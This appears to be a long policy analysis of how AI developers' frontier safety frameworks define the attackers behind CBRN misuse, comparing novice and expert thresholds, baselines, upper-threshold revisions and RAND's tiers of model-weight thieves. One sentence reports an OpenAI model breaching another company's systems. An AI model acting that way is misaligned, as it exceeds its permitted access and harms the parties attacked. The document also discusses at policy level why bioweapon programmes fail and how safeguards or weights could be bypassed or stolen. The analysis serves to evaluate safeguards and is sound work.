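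The hobbyists looked even less like the archetype. DIYbio had more than 2,000 members, but far fewer regularly did experiments, and those who did sophisticated work tended to be trained biologists. Many community laboratories had strict rules about access, and one in California required safety training even for members with formal qualifications. An attacker could avoid these laboratories, but would then lose access to their equipment and advice.

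### Novices, sub-experts and experts

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University studied past weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and the United States, whose staff had far more training and money than an amateur would. She argued that expertise and organisation had limited these programmes more than materials had. Even experienced staff could need years of repeated testing to complete some stages. According to the summary of *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she thinks policymakers still often underestimate the difficulty.

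Zhang divides people into three categories. Novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge and a background in a relevant discipline, but no practical experience of developing weapons. Experts have both the theory and the practical experience. By this standard, a professor of microbiology who has never worked on weapons is a sub-expert, as the Livermore physicists were in their own field. The lone operator would usually be a sub-expert too, so he is less formidable than readers might assume from the phrase "highly trained".

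Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel argue that even a group that recruited scientists would have problems, because the recruits would have to adapt their knowledge to unfamiliar surroundings and might refuse to work with one another. Tucker adds that solving technical problems takes repeated attempts in a stable workplace, which people in hiding rarely have. These arguments are persuasive for the ambitious weapons that states wanted. A group content with something much cruder could avoid some of the difficulties, so the obstacles to a small attack are probably lower than the history of state programmes suggests.

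*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, assessed what synthetic biology might make possible. Part of its framework covered what an actor would need for each capability. It separated three requirements that the image of the amateur conflates: access to expertise, access to resources, and organisational footprint, meaning roughly how large an organisation the work would need.

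The division makes claims of deskilling easier to check. A new kit might reduce the expertise a task requires while leaving its cost unchanged, and a commercial service might remove the need to buy a machine but not the need to know how to use the product. The framework also starts from a task and is used to work out who could do it, so readers don't have to guess which tasks a person could manage, as they do with an archetype. Later schemes, such as Zhang's, divide the attacker's attributes more finely.

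### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

Chatbots revived the dispute because they can answer questions and suggest what to try after a failure, which a printed protocol cannot. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that assessors should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think this reliance and inadequate tests have given AI developers a false sense of security.

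According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, they hold that knowledge stops being tacit once someone can put it into words. They then break practical skill into separate capabilities and argue that an AI model could give spoken or written guidance on each. On this view, the need for practical skill is a set of smaller problems rather than one large barrier, and a model could help solve many of them.

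Brent and McKelvey cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in 2011, as evidence that an untrained person can succeed. Breivik had no real scientific training, yet he made a bomb with information from the internet, and his notes describe how he adapted when things went wrong. Brent and McKelvey maintain that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

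The Breivik case shows that persistence can sometimes replace formal education. But he is one person, chosen because he succeeded. To judge how often this happens, we would need to know how many similar people tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals rather than organisms, and Vogel found that a procedure with fewer steps can still depend on hands-on skill. Breivik didn't use a chatbot, so if his case is evidence that amateurs can overcome the skill barrier, it is also evidence that they can do so without AI.

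The conversations are evidence about the quality of advice, not about what a beginner would do with it. In Collins's terms, a good adviser could supply much of the weak tacit knowledge and might replace some of the colleagues who provide the collective kind. It could tell a beginner how to practise a somatic skill, but the beginner would still have to practise. One question in the blog post is whether AI really lowers the barrier or only makes the parts that can be written down look deceptively easy. The Boston laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI access, which somewhat supports the second possibility.

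An earlier review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Brent and McKelvey. It found that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what internet access already allowed, and that information was only one part of the path to harm. It also acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out in detail how better information changes the chance of an attack. This weakens both positions, because without that account we can't judge how much the danger has changed from either the accuracy of a model's advice or its limits. Both works also assessed models that newer ones have since surpassed.

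Participants in the discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists distinguished two dangers that people often conflate in the dispute over amateurs. General-purpose chatbots may spread knowledge to more people, while specialised biological design tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do. A chatbot could also help the lone operator, who already has practical laboratory skills and mainly lacks colleagues from other disciplines. He may therefore gain more from the same advice than the amateur, who has been the focus of many people's fears.

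## The novice in developers' lower thresholds

AI developers wrote their lower thresholds with the amateur in mind, rather than the lone operator who already has laboratory skills, but they describe the amateur in very different ways. Zhang read the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and collected every phrase describing who might misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) did not describe an attacker for either kind of misuse.

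The table shows how the other eight developers describe the less skilled attacker in the CBRN parts of their policies. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Magic is an American start-up that builds AI for programmers.

| Developer | Date of policy | Less skilled attacker | What the phrase rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Education |
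| OpenAI | April 2025 | "novice", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Background in a relevant subject |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Resources |
| Meta | April 2026 | "low and moderate skill actors" | Skill |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "medium-skilled actor", with "STEM education" as the example | Skill, illustrated by education |
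| Amazon | February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | Lack of expertise |
| G42 | February 2025 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | Experience of one subject |
| Magic | July 2024 | "non-expert malicious actor" | Lack of expertise, plus intent |

Zhang points out that developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release models anyone can download and modify, mostly haven't published such descriptions. They cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it, so they arguably have the most reason to think beforehand about who will use it.

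### What the words measure

Microsoft and Anthropic both give a science education as an example of their attacker's background, but Microsoft calls this person medium-skilled while Anthropic calls the background basic. The same physics graduate could therefore rank in the middle of one company's scale and near the bottom of the other's. Meta uses "low" and "moderate" skill, and Zhang asks what separates the two. A degree is a poor guide to practical skill, since a mathematics graduate may never have worked in a laboratory.

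Several of the phrases set an upper limit on the attacker's ability but no lower limit. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be a school-leaver or an experienced chemist working outside her subject. If a model helped the chemist but not the school-leaver, it would be unclear from Amazon's phrase whether the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same difficulty. A model reaches its High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The definition doesn't specify whether the model must enable most novices or only the most capable few. If one in a thousand of the 20 million STEM graduates in Righetti's count could succeed with a model's help, that would be 20,000 people, but there would probably be no successes in a test of a few dozen typical novices.

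Google DeepMind's scale measures an attacker's resources rather than expertise. A retired virologist living on a small pension is poorly resourced but not a novice, so a model that helped only such people could count towards DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Anterola and colleagues think that "low to medium resourced" implies roughly the same expertise as the other two companies' wording. Righetti's types of attacker count against this inference, because the lone attackers with a bachelor's degree and with a doctorate have the same budget.

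Of the twelve developers, Magic describes its attacker most fully, but only for cyberattacks. The attacker is a malicious person at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could try to reproduce those conditions, but very few undergraduates have $1 million. Magic gives no budget or time period for CBRN weapons.

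The policies also differ in how far along the attack chain the model's help must extend. Anthropic's lower threshold covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, whereas OpenAI's covers help to create one. A model that helped novices make a known weapon but not deploy it would meet OpenAI's wording and might not meet Anthropic's.

DeepMind's threshold requires that the help result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", so an assessor also has to consider how many people would try and how often they would succeed. If hardly anyone wants to attack, a model could make novices much more capable and still add little expected harm. Anterola and colleagues class DeepMind's cyberattack threshold as based on outcomes and OpenAI's as based on capabilities, and they note that a model could meet OpenAI's without meeting DeepMind's. DeepMind's biological threshold has the same form, so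 their point should apply to it too.

### The baseline of 2021

OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so the total includes help that earlier chatbots already gave. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed with the tools of 2021, 5% with last year's chatbot and 7% with this year's. This year's chatbot then adds five percentage points over OpenAI's baseline, but only two over last year's chatbot. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could release a series of models that each added little, while the share of novices who could succeed kept rising.

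The fixed date also has a drawback, because a new model gets credit for help that people can already get elsewhere, such as from freely downloadable models. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold even if withholding it would make nobody safer.

Anthropic gives no baseline for its lower threshold, although it offers the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its upper one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, repeats the 2021 baseline but illustrates it with information that a "non-specialist" would find hard to get from the open internet or manuals. This example describes a slightly different person with different tools, because a non-specialist may have no relevant background and today's internet contains much that was not there in 2021.

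OpenAI also considers who the attacker is when deciding which dangers to track. It requires, among other things, that the harm be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using existing tools. A weapon that governments have been able to make for decades can therefore count as a new danger if a novice could make it with AI.

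### How the wording changed

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its framework with four levels of CBRN risk. At the medium level, a model helped existing experts to create a known threat. At the high level, it did the same for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and OpenAI gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example. At the critical level, it did so for anyone at all. (The high and critical levels also had separate conditions about novel threats.)

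A model ranked higher on the scale the less training its users needed. OpenAI explained that the risk from experts was limited because they already had the expertise and a reputation, whereas helping people with basic training was "a major increase in accessibility". This ranking makes sense if the danger grows with the number of people who could make a weapon, but less so if the people most likely to act are a few embittered specialists, like the lone operator Tucker and Zilinskas describe, who could use a model to fill gaps in what they know.

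The 2025 version kept the novice at the High level but removed the biology course and the clause about helping anyone at all. Under the trial version, a model that could guide complete beginners through making a known weapon would have been Critical, and OpenAI could not have continued developing it if it was still Critical after safeguards. The same model would now be High if it met none of the other conditions for Critical, so OpenAI could continue developing it but would have to add safeguards before releasing it. The change may matter little in practice, because a model that can guide a complete beginner through every step might well meet another Critical condition, such as carrying out the whole process through connected equipment.

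There is no longer a named threshold for experts seeking a known weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model that offers "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier of CBRN risk. A model could therefore help the lone operator a good deal and stay in that tier, as long as he wanted a known weapon and novices could not use the same help.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also narrowed the range of weapons in their lower thresholds. OpenAI's trial version covered all CBRN threats, but in 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It later explained that much of the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified and that attackers would also need nuclear material and specialised equipment. Anthropic's lower threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons. The narrower range suits the novice archetype,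 since a chatbot cannot supply a novice with nuclear material.

Anthropic's description of its attacker has been more stable recently. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 and then amended it several times, but when it revised the weapons thresholds in May, it changed only the one for novel weapons. None of the five substantive changes in the July version affected the lower threshold.

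OpenAI's wording may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement came after an OpenAI model breached another company's systems and OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Anterola and colleagues treated DeepMind's September 2025 version as current in July 2026.

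### Similar wording without a shared test

Anterola and colleagues wanted to find a minimum threshold that all developers could share. Developers word their lower biological thresholds similarly, which made these a promising place to start, but the researchers wanted a rule based on measurement.

An attempt to turn the biological threshold into a number failed for lack of evidence. The same attempt for cyberattacks produced a tentative limit, based on whether a model ever completes a standard simulated attack from start to finish. Most biological tests cover the stages of an attack that depend on information, but some of the later stages, where the potential consequences are greatest, have no agreed tests for AI. Those stages depend mainly on materials and practical skill, which a novice is especially likely to lack. A model could therefore score highly on the existing tests without being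 tested on the problems a novice would find hardest.

Anthropic no longer lists in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. It judges each model individually and explains its judgement in a system card, the report that accompanies a release. In the April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote of the lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". This uncertainty matters because the company's strongest protections against misuse by novices depend on that judgement. More testing alone would probably not resolve it, since testers would first have to agree on what counts as significant help and for whom.

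Anterola and colleagues claim that Anthropic called this wording a poor proxy for the real risk and would probably revise it, but the passages they quote do not support that claim for the lower threshold. Anthropic's complaint about a "very literal reading" concerned the threshold for novel weapons, which it revised in May. The wording of the novice threshold did not change, and it is still difficult to judge whether a model meets it.

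Vague descriptions of attackers also make it hard to say whether a test is realistic. Zhang notes that several developers promise realism. Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", and OpenAI tries to approximate the most that attackers could get out of a model. But a tester cannot match a test to an attacker the policy barely describes. Zhang's example is whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. A hundred attempts might suit a patient expert who can recognise the right answer. A novice often can't, so a model that was right only once might mislead the novice the other ninety-nine times.

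OpenAI also tests its models as though the novice, who has only a basic background in the relevant science, were skilled at getting the most from AI. This is reasonable for a developer that wants to avoid underestimating a model, since a beginner in biology may be good with computers or copy someone else's methods. But a worrying result may overstate what an ordinary novice would get from the same model.

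### Which models reached the threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. Fortune (2025) described "novice uplift" as letting people "with limited scientific knowledge" create dangerous weapons. OpenAI's definition is stricter, because it requires a basic technical background in a relevant field. Readers could reasonably have thought that OpenAI was worried about people with no scientific training.

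Anterola and colleagues list the decisions that the three companies had announced by April 2026.

| Model | Date | Decision on the lower threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Reached, provisionally | Precaution |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | November 2025 | Not reached | The company's assessment |
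| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Earlier decision maintained | Anthropic found the threshold hard to judge |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Treated as High | No separate finding about novices listed |

Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they could not be confident that their models fell short of the thresholds. None of these entries records a finding that novices could now make a weapon. According to OpenAI's governance framework, some of its tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold but cannot show that it has. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, it treated the model as if it had, even without direct evidence.

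Adding safeguards while a model's risk is uncertain is sensible, because wrongly assuming that the model is harmless could do far more harm than adding protections it does not need. But the decision to add them is weak evidence of what novices can do. A journalist who writes that GPT-5 "reached" the High level makes an uncertain judgement sound like an experimental result. The companies were cautious about claiming a finding, which is consistent with the Boston laboratory trial. That trial tested models from about the same period and found no clear benefit, though it does not show that later models would help as little.

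These decisions are also hard to reverse. Once Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, it would have needed better evidence to rule this out for a more capable successor. The number of models treated this way will therefore tend to grow even if nobody learns anything new about novices.

DeepMind reached a different answer for Gemini 3 Pro, possibly because the model was less helpful to novices than its rivals, or because DeepMind was more willing to rule out a danger. DeepMind also had to judge whether the help would cause additional expected harm at severe scale, which OpenAI's threshold does not require. The three companies' decisions therefore can't be used to rank their models by how much they would help the same person.

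### How the novice shapes the safeguards

A developer that worries mainly about novices will protect a model differently from one that worries about spies. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models at this threshold so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a general way round the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft of the model. It thought the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk.

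DeepMind reasoned similarly about outsiders. In a passage Zhang quotes, it argued that the attackers a model would help most with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be as skilled at stealing it as a cybercrime syndicate. This is plausible for a beginner in biology with little money. A computer scientist with no biological training could be an exception, since they might fit Anthropic's description of the novice and still be good at breaking into systems.

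Both arguments have a weak point, because the person who steals a model need not be the one who uses it to make a weapon. One skilled employee could copy a model and publish it, and any number of novices could then use it without safeguards. Anthropic allows for this but considers it the less likely route. Its conclusion depends on a judgement about how often employees steal and leak models, and the description of the novice is no basis for that judgement.

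Anthropic considers a wider group of people when it recommends safeguards for the whole industry than when it defines its lower threshold. For models at that threshold, it wants developers to argue convincingly that neither using nor stealing the model would significantly raise the chance of "individual users and relatively small teams" causing a catastrophe. These users need not be novices, so the argument has to cover a small team of doctoral biologists, even though Anthropic does not consider such a team when it assesses whether a model has reached the threshold.

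### The attacker in California's law and the EU's code

Governments have begun to require developers to publish documents like these. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet similar duties under the AI Act. Neither appears to define an attacker as specifically as OpenAI defines its novice.

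SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by the amount of harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, the threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold is the same whether the person responsible is a student or a professor.

OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code, defines CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by increasing the impact they could achieve. The term "malicious actors" specifies intent but not education, money or skill. The novice appears only later, in OpenAI's own risk tiers. Anthropic's compliance document likewise takes its attacker from the company's voluntary policy, reusing the phrase about basic technical backgrounds, as Zhang's survey shows.

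California's law can still affect which attackers matter, because it sets a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's voluntary framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 60 people would fall far short of that but exceed California's threshold. Small groups with crude weapons are more likely to manage an attack of that size than one that kills thousands, so a developer that took the legal threshold seriously would have to consider less ambitious attackers than its own policy requires.

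It would be hard for a regulator to insist that developers define "novice" precisely. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for falling below a shared standard. If the framework says only "novice", the developer has a lot of freedom to decide later whom it meant. Specifying the person's training, equipment, budget and time would make the developer's compliance easier to check and any violation easier for others to prove.

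## The expert and the well-resourced team in upper thresholds

Anthropic has described the novice in the same words since at least March 2025. Over the next fourteen months, it described the more capable attacker in its upper threshold in three different ways, each covering a different set of people.

### From state programmes to teams that lack a specialist

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added the upper threshold, which a model would reach by substantially improving the ability of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" to develop CBRN weapons. It could do so, for example, by helping to design a new weapon or by greatly speeding up a programme's existing work.

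Under the working definition Anthropic gave in an appendix, the model would have to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. That team of biologists could be a private group, whereas the attacker in the main text is a government that already has experts. The appendix also mentioned only biologists, although the threshold covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

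Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the state programme. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it with any "threat actors" and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. A government could still count, but so could a terrorist group or a company. Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and added the condition that the weapons threaten harms "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

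A model reached this version of the threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team. That is a low bar for experts, since saving them several months of reading would arguably count even if they could have managed without the model. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues discuss, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met the threshold on a "very literal reading" of its wording. It had not treated those models as crossing the threshold, so it was apparently applying a stricter test than the published one.

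Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to take a weapon from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic changed the threshold to this wording in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, explaining only that it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern", and kept it in the July version.

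Four footnotes make this more definite:

- The team might be a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic adds that it means the sort of team that real attackers could plausibly assemble.
- The "small number" of specialists might be hundreds.
- "Otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon must be capable of causing consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

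| Version | Attacker | Weapons | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | CBRN | Substantially improve the programme's ability to develop weapons | Not specified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Novel chemical and biological | Significantly help them obtain and deploy weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 |
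| 3.3, May 2026 (unchanged in 3.4) | Well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Novel chemical and biological | Replace the missing specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

### Who each version leaves out

Version 2.1 plainly covered a government programme that already employs one of the world's leading specialists and would work twice as fast with AI. Version 3.0 probably covered it too, provided that the programme's weapons were destructive enough. The current wording apparently does not, because the model would not supply expertise that the programme lacks.

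In version 2.1, a cult with $5 million and half a dozen recent PhDs matched only the description in the appendix, but it is now close to Anthropic's own example of an attacker. The appendix and the current footnote describe very similar people, so the latest revision partly moved an old working definition into the main text.

Tucker and Zilinskas described a lone operator, a trained biologist with a grudge, who doesn't fit comfortably under either current threshold. He is more skilled than the novice in the lower threshold but lacks the resources of the team in the upper one. If a model helped only people like him, Anthropic could truthfully say that the model had crossed neither threshold. Version 3.0 might have covered him, since "threat actors" can mean almost anyone.

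It is hard to say whether the current threshold is easier or harder to reach than the February one. Replacing a specialist is much more demanding than helping significantly. But a weapon now needs to match COVID-19 rather than far exceed it, so more weapons qualify.

The 2023 baseline also makes the threshold easier to reach, because help from earlier models counts towards the total, as it does under OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Anthropic had used 2023 before, explaining in version 2.1 that it wanted to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating, though it admitted that comparing against 2023 was hard in practice.

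The figure of "hundreds" shows how rare the missing specialist is meant to be. Righetti counted about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology. If there are 500 suitable specialists, all in that group, they make up one in 300 of it. Nearly everyone a newspaper would call an expert would therefore belong to the team and could not fill the specialist's role.

The rarity of specialists matters because a group needs one who is willing as well as able. Carson Mark and the other Los Alamos veterans made this point about nuclear terrorists in 1987. If one specialist in a thousand would agree to join a mass killing, a group choosing from 500 would probably find nobody, however much money it had. If a model could do the specialist's job, the group would not have to ask anyone and risk being reported to the police.

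This reasoning depends on Anthropic being right that expertise is the main barrier. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that expertise and organisation both limited past weapons programmes. If she is right, a team with such a model might still fail because its members couldn't work together. The current wording allows for this in principle, since the team must be able to finish the whole job. But testers would find a model's scientific advice much easier to measure than a team's ability to cooperate for two years.

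### The decisions so far

Anthropic's system cards call the lower threshold CB-1 and the upper one CB-2. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with fewer restrictions on Mythos. In September 2026, their *System Card* (2026) reported that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement Anthropic held "with some uncertainty".

Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it had not improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce experts.

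The newest decision concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic again decided the model had not reached CB-2. The card he quotes describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the originality of a small variation on existing work. In an exercise with teams of experts, no team's report scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

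Graders in the same exercise estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model was therefore saving experts more time, but it still made the kind of mistake a leading specialist should catch. This result would have brought the model closer to the threshold under version 2.1, which treated faster work as a reason for concern. It counts for much less under the current wording, because a model can greatly speed up experts' work without being able to replace the person in charge.

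Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher scores would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because Anthropic does not publish a pass mark. Without one, the company could judge that each new model falls just short, even if each improves a little on the last. Mowshowitz also doubted that this way of testing would give warning before a model overcomes these weaknesses.

Anthropic appears to handle doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached the lower threshold because it could not rule this out, as version 2.1 required it to do. In September 2026, it was somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1 but still treated the model as below the upper threshold. The decisions may be consistent, since a good case for a conclusion doesn't require certainty. But outsiders can't tell how much doubt would have changed the second decision.

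Anthropic assesses smaller models partly by comparing them with more capable ones. Anthropic (2026) ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, without human experts, because the model was not among the company's most capable. It then concluded that Haiku 5.5 could not have reached CB-2 because much more capable models had not. This reasoning is sensible if the earlier decisions were right, but an error about the strongest model would carry over to all the weaker ones.

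The decisions may also make less practical difference than they seem to, because Opus 5.5 already has much of the protection that the upper threshold calls for, even though it hasn't reached that threshold. If a model does reach it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It already gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than its weaker models have, and these limit some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

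Those broader limits affect legitimate scientists, and an upper threshold makes this hard to avoid. A novice asking for expert help may stand out, but a well-funded team of biologists planning an attack could look exactly like one doing legitimate research. Anthropic therefore gives vetted organisations access to Mythos through verification programmes, which means judging users' identity and intent, since their skill doesn't distinguish them from attackers.

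### OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons, called Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI specifies no team or budget, so the lone operator could qualify as this expert if he wanted to develop a new weapon, whereas Anthropic's current wording would require him to have money and colleagues.

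A model can also be Critical if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. The attacker would only need to want the weapon and own the equipment, so it would no longer matter whether they were a novice or an expert.

Meta's upper thresholds concern groups of high-skilled actors, which are closer to Anthropic's team, although Meta doesn't specify their funding. Microsoft describes both of its attackers by education, giving the medium-skilled one a science degree and the expert PhD-level training.

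Microsoft and Anthropic would differ on how to classify a woman who finished a doctorate in microbiology at a leading university last year. Microsoft would presumably treat her as an expert whose improvement counts towards its threshold. In Anthropic's example, she is one of the supporting staff, and the question is whether AI can fill the role of the much rarer person she would need to work for. A model that greatly improved her own work could therefore cross Microsoft's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

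Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has only one CBRN misuse threshold, which concerns attackers with low to medium resources. A model that helped only a rich, expert team produce something new would not cross any CBRN threshold that DeepMind has published. DeepMind may well consider such teams privately, but outsiders can't hold it to a standard it hasn't published.

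### RAND's five tiers of thief

These descriptions all concern people who use a model, but developers also have to consider people who steal one by copying its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The usual scale for ranking attackers who try to steal model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites in its security standard. RAND divides attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity" and compares each to the work of a given number of people with a set amount of time and money.

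| Tier | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with general security skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One such person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources |
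| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND pairs these tiers with five security levels. Each level should probably stop most attacks of the tier with the same number, so security level 4 (SL4) corresponds to the fourth tier.

The tiers are much more specific than "well-resourced", so a security team can ask whether ten professionals with $1 million would get in. They are also based on the operation rather than the organisation behind it. The same intelligence agency might spend $10 million on one target and far more on another, so a developer could not work out how much protection it needs from the label "state actor" alone.

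A weakness of the scale is that people, time and money all rise together, as they do in Righetti's five types of biological attacker. But an employee who already has access to the weights may need no helpers and hardly any money. RAND puts insiders in the third tier beside crime syndicates, which reflects how dangerous they are more than what they need.

### A weak user and a strong thief

At its lower threshold in 2025, Anthropic worried about a novice using a model but prepared for much more capable thieves, who might not be the people using it. These thieves included organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and governments that attack many targets at once without singling out Anthropic. Anthropic expected this security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its staff to work on security or closely related work.

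The rules for testing added a third kind of attacker, a "moderately resourced group." Anthropic committed to considering whether a model could reach a threshold after improvements such a group could make. One policy could therefore assume that a syndicate stole the model, a competent group improved it, and someone with a science degree used it. This is a reasonable worst case, but a reader who sees only the word "novice" would not know that it involves so many capable people.

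When Anthropic considered who might steal its model, it excluded governments that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources, because it judged that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This assumes that whoever steals the model will be the one to use it. A government that gains nothing from the model might still lose control of its stolen copy, and novices could then use it to do harm.

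About six weeks later, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Insiders without such access are "basic" regardless of skill, while even a mediocre engineer with the right permissions is sophisticated. The change also split RAND's third tier, because Anthropic still prepared for crime syndicates but no longer for sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to help them.

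At the upper threshold, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy assumed that both the user and the thief were governments. The threshold concerned state weapons programmes, and Anthropic expected it to require a standard designed to stop state-level thieves. The assumed user is now a team with a few million dollars and some recent PhDs, but the recommended protection is still roughly RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop a hundred people with a state's resources. Six biologists could not carry out such a theft, so the recommendation makes sense only if someone else might steal the model for them or lose control of it, or if a government might use it directly.

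SL4 is also only what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. In its own plan for the upper threshold, the company promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, and it says it can't commit alone to the industry-wide standard. The thief it has promised to stop may therefore be much weaker than the one it thinks developers should stop.

Which thieves developers should prepare for depends partly on politics. In Anthropic's view, the required security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime" for AI safety. If two rival governments both joined such a regime, developers could stop preparing for theft by those governments' intelligence agencies, even though the agencies would be just as capable of it.

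## Who stands in for the attacker in uplift trials

Students, contractors and working scientists have stood in for the attacker in uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for what such trials measure, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In the Boston laboratory trial, people with AI finished the core work slightly less often than people without it.

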